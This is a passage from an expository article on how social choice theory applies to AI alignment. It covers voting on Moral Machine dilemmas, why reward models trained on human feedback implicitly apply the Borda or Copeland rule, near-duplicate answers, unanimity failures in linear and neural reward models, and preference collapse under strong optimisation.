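| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 87.8% |
| Language-model answers | 26.0% | 74.5% |
| Charitable food distribution | 31.0% | 79.5% |
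| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 60.1% |

In theory, the loss can be almost total if a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans slightly the other way. None of the four data sets had this pattern, and the loss was smaller where majorities were larger on average. Some people still ended up worse off than they would have been with coin tosses.

To test the assumption of linear utilities, Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms to the model. This clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation, where treating preferences as linear reduced welfare by about 1 per cent. Elsewhere the loss was at most 4 per cent. For trolley problems, the linear model predicted choices little better than guessing, so the welfare figure there is based on a poor measure of what people want. The researchers also treated everyone's recorded choices as honest, so they estimated how much welfare a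 strategyproof rule loses but not how much lying it would prevent.

### Bad labels and dishonest labels

Labels alone rarely show why an annotator chose them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues studied two data sets of human feedback in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) and removed the annotators who answered most inconsistently. This reversed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A fairly small group of annotators can therefore change what a model learns.

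People answer inconsistently when they have no real opinion or make one up on the spot, so inconsistent answers aren't evidence that someone is gaming the rule. A skilled liar would more likely answer consistently, as if they sincerely held the false preference, and a filter for inconsistent annotators would not remove them.

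## How did the theory reach AI research, and how much of it carries over?

Computer scientists took up social choice theory in the late 1980s, first to find out how hard voting rules are to compute and then to combine the decisions of computer programs. From 2016 some of them proposed it as a way to settle ethical questions for machines, and since 2023 they have applied it to language models. Condorcet's cycles and Arrow's theorem carry over almost unchanged to training on human feedback. Conditions about the winner of an election need restating, because training produces scores for answers nobody has compared.

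### From economics to computer science

Until the 1980s, most people who studied social choice were economists, political scientists and philosophers. They asked which conditions a rule satisfies, but seldom how long it would take to find the winner. In 1989 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved that finding the winner under Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. The winner under that rule is the alternative at the top of the ranking closest to people's own, and with 20 alternatives there are more than two billion billion rankings to check. They also studied how hard it is to manipulate a vote.

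AI researchers could use voting because programs with different goals or information also need to make joint decisions. In 1991 Eithan Ephrati and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed that software agents use Clarke's payments to agree on a plan. In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues treated search engines as voters and merged their rankings of web pages. A page that ranked high on one engine through manipulation would finish low if most of the others ranked it low. Dwork's group considered Kemeny's rule ideal for merging the rankings but approximated it because the exact calculation was too slow.

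Computational social choice became a distinct field in the early 2000s, and a biennial workshop began in 2006. Thirty-six of its members wrote the *Handbook of Computational Social Choice*, published in 2016, which covers voting, the fair division of goods and the formation of coalitions. Some of the field's problems involve too many alternatives to list. For example, if a town votes on 20 yes-or-no proposals and the value of each depends on the others, a voter would have to rank over a million possible combinations of results. Researchers turned to AI and logic for compact ways to represent such preferences, according to *Computational Social Choice*, a web page from the ILLC, a research institute in Amsterdam.

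Two of the handbook's editors, Vincent Conitzer and Ariel Procaccia, later applied the field to machine ethics. In 2016 Joshua Greene and four colleagues made the first proposal of this kind, which was to add an ethical principle to a group decision as an extra "dummy" voter. In 2017 Conitzer and others proposed building models of several people's moral values and letting the models vote. They hoped that combining the votes would cancel out one person's moral mistakes. Mahendra Prasad's book chapter *Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem* followed in 2018.

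### A vote on car crashes

Procaccia and others soon built such a system, described in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad et al., 2017). They took their data from Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab. In each session, a visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one of two groups. Each group was made up of passengers or of pedestrians crossing legally or illegally, and could include any of 20 kinds of character, such as pregnant women, doctors, elderly people and dogs. The researchers used 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

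They described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many doctors a group contained, and estimated a list of weights βᵢ for each respondent i. The respondent's score for an outcome x is the weighted sum βᵢ·x, and the probability that she chooses x over another outcome z is

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ·x − βᵢ·z),

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve up to that value. If the scores are equal, she is equally likely to choose either outcome. If x leads by one point, she chooses it about 84 per cent of the time. The researchers picked the weights that made each person's actual choices most probable.

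A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the models' weights in advance. The car would use the average weights to score the available outcomes and choose the one with the highest score, but only if there was no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle it.

The researchers proved that, under this averaged model, it hardly matters which voting rule the car uses. Any rule that treats voters alike and outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for gaining support, will accept the outcome with the highest average score. Plurality and the Borda count therefore give the same result, and removing one outcome never changes the order of the rest. But the rules agree only because averaging has already replaced many models with one. In the 55/45 profile, plurality elects A and Borda elects B. If people have the utilities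 from the first case of the earlier example, the average scores are 0.55 for A and 0.945 for B, and every such rule applied to the averaged model picks B.

The system is therefore closer to adding up utilities than to holding an election, and the statistical model determines how much each person's utility counts. Because the model assumes the same amount of random error for everyone, it gives people whose answers are more consistent more weight in the average.

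To test the averaging, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choice with the Borda winner from rankings generated by the individual models. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the two matched 98.2 per cent of the time with two outcomes and 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging the models loses little compared with counting their rankings as votes. The researchers could not check whether the models capture what people think, because nobody knows what all 1.3 million would have chosen together.

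Their simulations give reason for doubt. With 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models picked the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time when there were 10 features, but only 74.6 per cent when there were 20. Moral Machine had more features and about half as many comparisons per voter. Later research found that individual models predict better when they share information. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found individual models too inaccurate for the Moral Machine data and instead used one model per country as the voters.

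The same approach had better data in a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the subject. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models of their preferences predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

### Objections to the vote

Even with perfect models, averaging can give a minority less than its share of influence. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) studied a population of two groups, with full agreement within each. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow. The arrows have the same length, and the angle between them measures how much the groups disagree. The minority gets its way less often as that angle grows. If it makes up 30 per cent of the population, the average matches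 its choice in about 26 per cent of disputed cases when the arrows are at right angles, and in about 13 per cent when they are 150 degrees apart.

Lying makes this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can report weights that make the average exactly match its own true preferences. A stable outcome, in which neither group wants to change its report, may not exist, but Feffer and colleagues proved that whenever one does, the majority wins every dispute.

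Other critics think the researchers asked the wrong question. Jaques (2019) writes in *Why the moral machine is a monster* that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy". Someone who has to choose between hitting a baby and hitting an elderly person may choose to spare the baby. But if every car follows that rule, children can run about safely in a supermarket car park, while old people cannot go there. Sparing people who cross legally may seem reasonable in a single crash, but as a general rule it imposes the death penalty for jaywalking. A question about a single crash also leaves out other options, such as guardrails and better-placed crossings.

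A partial answer to this objection from social choice theory is to ask people to compare rules instead of crashes. That would be harder, since they would have to imagine the effects of each rule. The problem also arises with language models. An annotator may reasonably like an answer that recommends a particular charity without wanting a model to recommend it to millions of people.

Jaques also objects to what people chose. The website's respondents tended to favour fit and wealthy people over overweight and homeless ones. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise from hasty or ill-informed answers to cancel out, but averaging does not remove a prejudice that most respondents share. The researchers acknowledged that using features such as gender and profession at all was contentious. Leaving them out would prevent the car from acting on some prejudices, but the designers would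 be overruling the vote.

According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Hubert Etienne objected that the respondents were disproportionately tech-savvy and gave immediate reactions instead of reasoned judgments, and that nobody would be properly responsible for the car's decisions. In the abstract of his talk *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Etienne called the theories of computational social choice a great danger for democracies. *The Immoral Machine* rejects the assumption that citizens' agreement makes it morally permissible to program cars to follow their preferences. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) makes a related criticism of researchers who use such dilemmas to measure whether an algorithm acts ethically.

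These objections are weaker against the food charity's system, because its voters were informed, were affected by the decisions, and were choosing among acceptable recipients. Voting is a reasonable way to make such a choice, but a vote cannot show that it is right for a person's job to determine whether she lives.

### From cars to language models

Noothigattu and colleagues combined people's models in an explicit step. Standard human-feedback training has no such step, because developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward model to them. Researchers from both fields discussed this at a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023, and twelve of them then wrote a position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024). They argued that developers who collect feedback have to decide whom to ask, what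 to ask and how to combine the answers, and that social choice theorists have long studied such decisions. They also observed that there had "not yet been much work" connecting social choice theory to the alignment of modern AI systems.

One of their examples shows why the choice of rule matters. Twenty-three people rank three answers:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
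| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each of the three answers wins under a different well-known voting rule. C wins the Borda count with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Under instant-runoff voting, C has the fewest first places and drops out, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The majorities form a cycle, and a rule that discards the narrowest majority, A's over B, makes B the winner.

Conitzer and colleagues proposed making this choice openly. Several annotators could rank the same answers, and developers could combine the rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate an answer, use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of the public, and combine those ratings. The system could even run this simulated vote for every prompt. This would extend the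 Moral Machine approach to language models, and it would also depend on accurate models of people.

They also pointed out that some familiar conditions matter more for chatbots than for elections. Suppose 52 per cent of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one, but the ballot lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options. If its supporters split evenly between the floors, the Indian restaurant wins by plurality with 48 per cent. Theorists call such near-duplicates *clones*. Restaurants rarely have them, but a chatbot can word the same answer in many ways.

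The Berkeley meeting was the first of a series. SC4AI (Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety) lists workshops for every year from 2023, with the next due in Montréal in February 2027. Three of its four organisers co-wrote the position paper. The subject has also reached university teaching. In 2025, Sang Truong, Andreas Haupt and Sanmi Koyejo published the textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, which shares its title with a Stanford course. By June 2026 there was enough research for Halpern and colleagues, including Procaccia, to survey.

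There is much less evidence that developers use this work. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce annotators' labels to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. This changes which voting rule the training applies, but developers do it to remove minority labels as noise, not because they chose the rule for its properties. An and Du likewise write that machine-learning systems often carry out social choice implicitly, without anyone examining the values involved. Anthropic and OpenAI have experimented with public input, but neither the position paper nor the survey identifies a commercial language model whose developers chose an aggregation rule on the basis of social choice theory.

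### What carries over from elections

Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compared the two settings:

| | Election | Human-feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | A fixed, finite list | All possible prompts and answers |
| What people report | Often a full ranking | Comparisons of a few pairs |
| Who takes part | A fixed set of voters | Evaluators who may not represent the public |
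| Result | One or more winners | A score for any answer, including new ones |
| Test of success | Conditions on the rule, or the winner's value to voters | How well the scores or the trained model do on new prompts |

The developers' task can be divided into combining people's preferences and extending them to new answers. Researchers concentrated almost entirely on the second problem, an approach that makes sense only if evaluators do not seriously disagree.

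Condorcet cycles carry over directly, because they occur in people's preferences regardless of how those preferences are collected. Arrow's theorem also carries over if everyone has ranked a fixed list of answers to one prompt. Scores put the answers in order, so no method of deriving scores from the rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions. Collecting more labels or training a larger reward model does not change this. The theorem may not apply, though, if people choose less consistently between answers they value almost equally, because their comparisons then contain more information than rankings do.

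May's theorem requires several people to vote on the same pair of answers, so it is of little use when each pair goes to a single annotator. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies directly only if the system always gives one winning answer. Gibbard's later theorem on lotteries covers models that choose at random among answers. Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a concern when there are very many alternatives and the result is a set of scores. They cite research on classifiers in which about 10 per cent of evaluators had to coordinate to change the result substantially. But a later result by Kleine Buening and colleagues about a single dishonest annotator shows that having many alternatives does not necessarily prevent manipulation.

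Some conditions have no clear equivalent in AI training. One requires that an alternative ranked first by a majority must win, but training does not aim to pick a single winner. Other conditions can be restated. In Dai and Fleisig's version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values one answer more than another by at least some margin, the preferred answer's score must be higher by that margin too. This must hold even for answers and people absent from the training data, which is much more than Arrow required. Halpern and colleagues explain that reward models can fail even Arrow's original condition if they score answers by a limited set of features.

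Restating a condition can also change what it requires. An election rule is *Condorcet consistent* if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Dai and Fleisig intend their version to capture majority preference, but it is based on how much more people value one answer than another on average, which makes it a utilitarian condition. That average can contradict the majority. In the first case of the 55/45 example, A is the Condorcet winner, but people value B more by an average of 0.395, so the new condition requires B to score higher.

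Distortion, the worst-case loss of welfare from using limited information, needs more adaptation. In an election, theorists can consider every set of utilities that fits the ballots. In AI training, the possible answers are unlimited and the comparisons are noisy, so too many sets of utilities fit. Dai and Fleisig suggest restricting the worst case to particular ways labels can mislead. For example, someone may prefer longer answers and answers free of gender stereotypes, but care much more that the model learns to avoid stereotypes. If her labels mostly reflect length, a reward model can predict them accurately and still miss what matters most to her.

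## Which voting rule does training on human feedback apply?

Training on human feedback ranks answers by the Borda count in an idealised case, where developers know how the whole group compares every pair of answers and the reward model can give each answer any score. In practice, many developers replace the labels on each pair with a majority verdict, which produces Copeland's rule instead. The candidate answers also usually include near-copies, which shift Borda scores even though nobody's preferences have changed. A real reward model computes its scores from a limited set of features, so it can rank an answer below one that everybody likes less.

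### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let r(x) and r(y) be the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The model assumes that a person chooses x over y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and the *sigmoid function* σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, 1 gives 73 per cent and 3 gives 95 per cent. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

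Developers look for the scores that make the annotators' actual labels most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the *Bradley–Terry loss*,

L(r) = −Σ log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

where the sum runs over all the comparisons, w is the answer the annotator chose, l is the one she rejected, and log is the natural logarithm. A comparison adds 0.69 to the loss if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2.

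### Why the scores follow Borda

Suppose the developers know P(x, y), the share of people who prefer x to y, for every pair of answers, and give every pair equal weight. The loss becomes

L(r) = −Σ P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where each pair appears twice in the sum, once in each order. Suppose also that each score is free, so that developers can raise or lower it without moving any other. The proof then takes three steps.

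1. Raise the score of one answer, x, very slightly. Each of its comparisons changes the loss at the rate σ(r(x) − r(y)) − P(x, y). This is the share of people who should choose x over y according to the scores, minus the share who really do.
2. Where the loss is lowest, a tiny change in r(x) makes no difference, so these terms add up to zero. For every answer x, therefore, Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ P(x, y), where both sums run over x's rivals. The right-hand side is x's Borda score, measured in shares of people.
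3. Add ½ to both sides, for an imaginary contest between x and itself. The left-hand side is now the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all the answers, with t = r(x). This is the same function of t whichever answer we started with, and it rises whenever t rises. One answer therefore scores higher than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

In the 55/45 profile, where 55 people rank A over B over C and 45 rank B over C over A, the fitted scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. They match the totals in step 2 but none of the separate comparisons:

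| Comparison | People who prefer the first | Prediction from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% | 37% |
| A against C | 55% | 73% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's two figures add up to 110 in both columns. The reward model puts B well ahead of A although a majority prefers A.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who studied tournament results in 1929. Bradley and Terry found it independently, as did others, but they all assumed the comparisons followed the model's formula. Lowell Anderson and three colleagues stated the result in close to its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to human-feedback training. They added a small penalty on large scores, (λ/2) Σ r(x)², where λ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The penalty guarantees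 that a best set of scores exists and leaves their order the same as Borda's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues state the theorem for any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. For example, Anthropic released a data set in which some annotators judged how helpful an answer was and others judged how harmless it was. If developers pool these labels, the Borda count combines the two criteria as if they were two groups of voters. To detect such conflicts, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. On the pooled data, the range showed where helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Lowering the scores of answers with a wide range made the reward model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts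 written to get around a model's safety training.

### Taking a majority vote first

The proof above works for any table of shares, so it still applies when developers reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before they fit the scores. Every share is then 0 or 1, so the sum of an answer's shares is the number of majority contests it wins. Ranking alternatives by that number is *Copeland's rule*, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951.

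In the 55/45 profile, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A gets the highest reward. Because the majority labels all agree with the ranking A over B over C, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the scores widen. The gaps stay finite only if training penalizes large scores or stops early. A's narrow win over B has the same effect on the scores as a unanimous one, so the reward model may treat a disputed preference as nearly certain. In a Condorcet cycle of three answers, each wins one contest, so all three get the same score.

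*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a related 2025 proof by Jiancong Xiao and others that training respects pairwise majorities and puts a Condorcet winner first if a single evaluator labels each comparison. With one label per pair, the recorded shares are again 0 or 1, but one label is weak evidence of what the population prefers. If a random member of the 100 compares A with B, the label favours B 45 per cent of the time.

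### The case for Borda

The Borda count has merits as a way to handle disagreement, even though developers did not choose it deliberately. An answer gets a high Borda score if most people find it acceptable compared with most of its rivals. Halpern and colleagues describe the winner as the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and note that polarising answers score lower under the rule. In the 55/45 profile, 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. It seems reasonable to care about that difference when a system gives everyone the same answer. Maskin's theorem, which singles out the Borda count, is another argument for it.

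Borda's critics dislike the same feature because letting broad, lukewarm acceptance beat strong support favours bland answers over distinctive ones. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates this with five people ranking three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins by 7 points to 6 over blue, although three of the five like blue best. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, but someone who wants a colour that all five would accept may find it sensible.

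The defence is weaker if the aim is to maximise welfare, because Borda scores don't directly measure how strongly people feel. In the second set of utilities given earlier for the 55/45 profile, A is worth 95.5 in total and B only 50.5, yet B still gets the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but seriously harms those who need the money. Copeland's rule would not help these students either, since they also lose the majority vote.

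An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with. Election officials publish a list of candidates, but in training a language model usually generates the answers that annotators compare, and nobody has decided how many there should be of each kind.

### Near-copies

Suppose the 100 people compare nine wordings of B instead of one, and split evenly between any two of them:

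| | Comparisons won, one wording of B | Score | Comparisons won, nine wordings of B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0.99 | 55% | 3.07 |
| B (each wording) | 72.5% | 1.52 | 54.5% | 3.05 |
| C | 22.5% | 0 | 4.5% | 0 |

A now leads, although nobody's opinion of A, B or C has changed. B's unanimous win over C was one of its two contests and is now one of ten. A's score relative to C has also tripled, because C now loses almost every comparison. Extra wordings of C would instead help B.

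Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a standard that rules this out. If someone adds an answer very similar to an existing one, the newcomer should get nearly the same score as its twin, and all the existing scores should stay nearly the same. They prove that standard training fails this test and propose a weighted loss that passes it:

L(r) = −Σ w(x) w(y) P(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)².

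The new term, w(x), measures how unusual x is. To calculate it, developers represent every possible answer as a point in a space where similar answers lie close together. Then w(x) is the share of the space that lies nearer to x than to any other candidate. Near-copies split a region between them, so each gets less weight. The scores follow a Borda count in which each of an answer's rivals counts according to its weight.

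For example, three answers might sit at three corners of a square. The top-right answer and the one diagonally opposite each have a weight of 0.375, and the third has 0.25. Adding a near-copy a tenth of a side to the left of the top-right answer cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, while the other two answers fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

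Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the request "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that focused on romance got the highest average reward, but after they added near-copies, those about art did. The weighted loss gave about the same rewards with and without the near-copies. The test used only one prompt and simulated annotators, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

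The repair depends on a judgment about which answers are similar. Developers have to choose how to turn text into points, how to measure distance, and which region counts as the space of possible answers. The guarantee assumes that people value nearby answers almost equally, but two answers that differ only by the word "not" may lie close together and mean opposite things. The choice of region can also decide which answer wins. In the 55/45 profile, the weighted loss ranks B first only if C takes up more than 10 per cent of the space. If C represents a rare kind of answer with a smaller share, A comes first.

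### Ranking against everyone's wishes

When each answer's score can be set freely, training always respects a unanimous preference. If everybody prefers x to y, then x gets at least as many votes as y against any third answer, and all the votes against y. But a reward model can't store a separate score for every possible answer. It represents each answer as a list of numbers, called *features*, and calculates the score from them.

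Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features and training adjusts only the weights. They proved that even when everybody prefers one answer to another, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can give the preferred answer a lower score. This can happen even if the developers have every annotator's complete ranking.

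Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the intuition using one annotator and three answers. To put numbers on their example, suppose the features are detail and warmth, measured relative to an ordinary answer, and the annotator weights detail at 0.5 and warmth at 1. The trained weights may be any two numbers whose squares add up to 1.

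| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the annotator | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator prefers Y to Z, but the trained scores rank Z above Y. Two of the three comparisons involve X, which stands out for its detail, so the loss is lowest with a weight of about 1.00 on detail and 0.06 on warmth. Getting Y and Z in the wrong order adds very little to the loss because the two are so alike. The total loss is 1.34, compared with 1.68 for weights in the same proportion as the annotator's own.

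The limit on the size of the weights matters here because, without it, training could enlarge all the gaps between scores until the model got every comparison right. No limit is needed when annotators disagree, because a large gap between the scores of two disputed answers increases the training loss whichever answer scores higher, which keeps the weights small.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses two groups of annotators that rank three widely spaced answers in opposite orders. Suppose two thirds of the annotators value both features equally, while the rest dislike the first and ignore the second. With suitable answers, training puts a weight of about 0.47 on the first feature and almost none on the second. Now add a near-copy of one answer that loses a little of the first feature and gains twice as much of the second. The majority prefers the copy because the gain outweighs the loss, and the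 minority prefers it because it has less of what they dislike. Yet the copy scores lower, because the feature it gains has almost no weight.

If each comparison is labelled with the majority's preference, and those preferences form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, training finds that ranking. But Ge and colleagues proved that any rule that uses only majority verdicts and must return a ranking that some set of weights can produce will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference. The same verdict can come from a 51 per cent majority or from everyone, so when the rule has to reverse a verdict, it may reverse a unanimous one.

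Their repair starts from Copeland's rule and fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the remaining answers in order of how many majority contests they win, and picks the first that some set of weights can put there without disturbing the places already filled or reversing a unanimous preference. The result matches the majority ranking whenever some set of weights can produce it. An answer that a majority ranks first always comes first, and the winner stays first if someone moves it up her list.

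Developers would need to know, or estimate from samples, which preferences are unanimous and which option each majority prefers. Ge and colleagues also assume that, for each annotator, some set of weights exactly reproduces that person's ranking. Without that assumption, there may be no ranking that respects every unanimous preference, in which case the method returns nothing.

### Larger models and better data

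Hollender and Kraiczy show that using a more flexible reward model does not remove the problem as long as the model's size is fixed. They prove that unanimity can fail when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also fail when the score is computed by a neural network that has one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and a limit on the size of its parameters. Three annotators, two of whom share a ranking, are enough for unanimity to fail.

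For polynomials, the proof uses enough answers that only one polynomial of the chosen degree fits them best, and that polynomial ranks two answers in the opposite order from the one everyone prefers. It uses 8 answers for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. A larger model could avoid this reversal for any particular set of answers, but a language model can always produce more. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

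In all these proofs, the two answers in the reversed pair are nearly identical, so a single reversal may do little harm. Large groups of annotators are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that violates the condition could then score an answer higher than one that is both more helpful and less harmful.

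They also looked for a remedy in the data. Each comparison has a direction, which shows how the two answers' features differ, and a length, which shows by how much. In the detail and warmth example, long comparisons in one direction outweighed a short one in another. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward model respects unanimity, even for answers outside the data, if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two voters want different things. If the lengths vary, unanimity can still fail despite even coverage of directions. They show this with a counterexample added when revising the paper, whose proof they completed with help from OpenAI's GPT-6.

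Developers can make the lengths equal by rescaling each comparison. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new data, since real reward models use hundreds of features or more. Even with ideal data, training doesn't always follow majorities, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two groups want different weights, following the majority would mean switching from the first group's weights to the second's once the second group's share passes 50 per cent, with no compromise.

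### What it costs to impose the conditions

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measure how far a linear model falls short for a given set of features and comparisons. Suppose three answers have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 2. A linear score can only rise or fall with the feature, so it can never put the middle answer first. If the weight is 1, the middle answer needs a bonus of just over 1 to come first. Nasipuri and colleagues call such a correction *slack*. Their method finds the smallest total slack needed for the scores to match every unanimous and majority preference by a chosen margin. If majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous ones.

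Their October 2026 paper makes no assumption about how people rank the answers or how developers collected the comparisons. It proves that the total slack needed is at most about m²/4 times the margin, where m is the number of answers, and that some data require at least half of this. But only answers in the data have slack, so a new answer gets its score from the linear part alone, which may still reverse preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second version that also penalises the linear part for each preference it gets wrong. This reduces the errors but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them.

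They tested this version on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They drew 500 groups at a time, which gave 2,000 statements, and described each statement by 768 features. The table shows how often the linear part reversed people's preferences:

| Preferences reversed | Bradley–Terry training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
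| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |

The researchers counted errors on the same rankings they used to fit the weights, so the figures don't measure how well either method ranks new statements. Some of the majority reversals would also occur with free scores, because the Borda count can go against a majority, as it does when it puts B above A. Free scores would prevent the reversals of unanimous preferences, since a Borda ranking never contains any.

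## What is lost when a collective score is optimised hard?

Hard optimisation can make a model give one answer almost every time, even when people are nearly evenly split. It can also push the model towards an answer that serves people badly if the scores miss how strongly they feel. Pairwise comparisons reveal strength of feeling only in part, so every method that relies on them risks losing some welfare.

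### From scores to behaviour

Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to maximise its average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a single prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and π(y) the probability after training. The usual penalty is 1/β times the *KL divergence*, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained policy's answers. If training finds the best possible policy, then

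π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the answer's score and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Moving a tiny amount of probability from an answer x to an answer y changes the average score at the rate r(y) − r(x) and the penalty at the rate (1/β) × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x))]. At the best policy the two rates are equal for every pair of answers, so log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must equal β × r(y) plus a constant that is the same for all answers, which is the formula above.

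In the 55/45 profile, the fitted scores were about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C. Suppose the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time. After optimisation with β = 1, it gives B about 55 per cent of the time, A 33 per cent and C 12 per cent. With β = 10, it gives B about 99.5 per cent of the time. The gap between the scores of B and A stays at 0.53, but the ratio of their probabilities is exp(0.53β), which grows from 1.7 to 200.

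### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *preference collapse* for the extreme form of this, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority's preferences. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, and the reward model captures this exactly, with a gap of 0.04 between the scores. If the policy starts out giving each answer equally often, optimising with β = 1 reproduces the 51/49 split, but with β = 100 the majority's answer appears 98 per cent of the time. Better data would not prevent this, because the reward model in the example has no errors.

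The starting policy also matters. If it gives the majority's answer 20 per cent of the time, training with β = 1 raises that to only 21 per cent. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety and ignores the starting policy, so that the best policy matches the probabilities implied by the scores. In tests on two small language models, this brought the policy 29 to 41 per cent closer to those probabilities. However, matching them in the 55/45 profile means giving C 12 per cent of the time, although all 100 people think B is better.

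In practice, β is typically far above 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to β = 1,000. A gap of 0.1 between two scores then makes the better answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When two answers have equal scores, no value of β changes their relative probabilities, so the one that starts out rarer stays rarer. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. Their remedy adjusts the scores of answers above a chosen quality threshold so that they end up equally likely.

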